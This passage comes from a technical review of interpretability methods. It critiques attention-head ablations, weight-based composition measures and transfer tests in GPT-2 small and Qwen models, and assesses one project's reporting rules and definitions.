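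These induction scores measure what heads do on copying text, usually through their attention patterns, and not the heads' weights. The study therefore doesn't show whether composition scores would have ranked the models in the same way. But if a head can perform induction without the model relying on it for a task, then weights that merely allow induction are even weaker evidence that the model relies on the head. To check the fifth premise, researchers need to remove the connection, measure the effect on the behaviour in question and on unrelated tasks, and compare it with the effect of removing matched random heads.

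### Ablations that give the wrong answer

If a weight measure indicates a connection but an ablation finds no effect, the ablation may be faulty. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small and found that it didn't remove individual heads.

The code set a block of 64 entries in the attention layer's output to zero, as if each head had its own block. But W_O spreads each head's result over all 768 entries before the heads' outputs are added together. If head A writes (1, 1) and head B writes (1, −1), the total is (2, 0). Removing head A should leave (1, −1). Setting the first entry to zero instead leaves (0, 0), because it removes the first half of what each head wrote. The correct method sets the head's 64 internal numbers to zero before applying W_O.

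Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects found by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five most important heads under one method were among the top five under the other.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of damage. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task used for comparison. The arithmetic score couldn't fall any further, and on the copying task, removing a head could lower the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing any answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which reflects such drops.

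The last check used matched controls. Huang used half of the examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half.

| Heads removed | Average fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

The five heads matter for copying, since none of 1,000 random sets of heads had as large an effect. But they also matter for arithmetic. Their effect on copying was 0.139 larger than their effect on arithmetic, and random sets sometimes produced a difference that large (p = 0.078). In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The results therefore don't show that these heads have a special role in copying.

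The five heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. None of them is previous-token head 4.11 or one of the induction heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, although the task is a standard example of induction. For those heads, composition scores and attention patterns agree, and Li's edit to head 5.1 made the model's predictions on repeated text much worse. First-layer heads may rank higher because many later components use their output, while several induction heads can compensate for one another. Huang also set the heads' outputs to zero, which never happens in training, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar input.

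A null ablation result is stronger evidence against a connection when the test is more likely to detect a real one. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident in a connection based on a weight score, and the ablation has a 5% false-positive rate. If backup heads hide the effect so often that the ablation detects only 40% of real connections, a null result lowers confidence to 39%. If the ablation detects 95% of them, a null result lowers confidence to 5%. A null result is strong evidence against a connection only if the experimenter has removed the right thing, used prompts that activate the connection, disabled likely backups, and shown that the same test detects a connection already known to exist.

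### Testing what a head contributes

A successful ablation does not establish what the head does, either. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined heads that had passed the usual tests in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparisons between items, and calculations with dates and clock times.

A set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked like a good candidate for a role in clock arithmetic. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on that task and by at most 0.486 on the others. Simple classifiers could also distinguish the tasks using the outputs of such heads. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, 0.0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

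Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt that asks for addition into a matching prompt that asks for subtraction. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have shifted towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head was therefore passing on something general about the prompt, not the operation, though the first measurement alone would have looked like evidence that it carried the instruction to add.

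None of the other heads that Quirke reports testing this way passed cleanly. A related experiment used singular directions of the activity in another Qwen head, 14.15. Adding a signal along these directions raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222 but changed none of the model's answers, even when competing answers were almost equally likely.

These negative results have limits. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also checked whether the method could move a signal known to be reusable. The method raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, the method overrode the explicit instruction in only one of three training runs. The main test always involved an explicit instruction,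 so it might miss a real signal. Quirke therefore does not rule out that some heads carry an operation.

Structural evidence would have helped here. Head 0.0 is in the first layer, so it can read only individual tokens, not anything the model has computed about the request. It could pass on the word "plus", but it was unlikely to be where the model selects the operation.

### Plausible but not causal

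The Mechanistic Validity project (no authors named on its main web pages, overview dated 16 May 2026) has made this use of structural evidence a formal criterion. Its *Structural Evidence* describes weights as evidence of what a head could do, which is necessary but not sufficient for a function. In the project's terms, suitable weights make a claim plausible, but only an intervention can make it causal. For example, the project found a learned feature direction whose cosine with head 8.6's W_OV is 0.82. It counts this as support for the head's place in the indirect-object circuit, but not as proof that the circuit uses the feature.

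For each component in a proposed circuit, the reporting rule requires:

- its layer and position, and why theory predicts them
- at least one relevant weight measure, with its value
- a comparison with random heads from the same layer
- a note of anything unexpected, such as an early head in a late-stage role.

This is a good minimum. The last item, for example, would have drawn attention to head 11.0 in Huang's list. Mechanistic Validity calls for confidence intervals based on resampled prompts, but a number computed from the weights alone is the same for every prompt, so it would also help to report how much that number varies between training runs.

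The project also argues that structural evidence can rule out a component whose weights cannot perform a computation. This is true when the weights make the computation impossible, for example when the product W_QK W_OV is zero. A low value on a summary measure is not enough to rule a component out, as the subspace overlap between duplicate-token head 3.0 and inhibition head 7.9 showed.

According to Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families*, agreement between a weight measure and an intervention is stronger support than agreement between two interventions. Backup heads can distort the results of two interventions in the same way, but they have no effect on a weight measure. Mechanistic Validity adds that the agreement must be specific to the task. If both methods pick the same heads for every task, they may share a bias, for example toward heads with large norms.

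Weight measures and patching can identify almost entirely different circuits, as the Mechanistic Validity project found. Its *B09 — Weight Classifier* describes a program that uses rank, norm and alignment to predict which heads belong to a circuit. It compares the result with circuits from attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It measures agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The project's *Design Principles* reports a similarity of about zero, whereas two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small would have about five heads in common and a similarity of about 0.1. The project recommends publishing such a disagreement as a finding, since either method could be wrong or each could be detecting something different.

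Several of the project's definitions differ from the original ones, in addition to its rule that copying heads should be close to rank one and its use of "V-composition" for connections into W_QK:

| Subject | Mechanistic Validity | Original definition or later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | uses squared singular values and credits "Roy & Bhatt" | Roy and Vetterli use unsquared singular values |
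| Size of W_Qᵀ W_K | head dimension by head dimension | stream width by stream width, for Elhage and colleagues' W_QK |
| Shapes of W_O and W_V | the same, so W_O W_V is undefined | opposite, so the product is as wide as the stream |
| Symmetric W_QK | a sign of attention based on position | in GPT-2 small, Li found symmetry in heads that match identical tokens |

The second and third rows may be slips in notation. The last two entries come from Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, which also uses the W_Q W_Kᵀ convention. The first and last rows can change a conclusion, because squaring the singular values can greatly lower the effective rank, and following the symmetry rule would lead a researcher to label GPT-2's duplicate-token heads as positional, although they work by comparing tokens. The reporting rule doesn't depend on any of these definitions, so researchers can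 follow it with formulas from the original papers.
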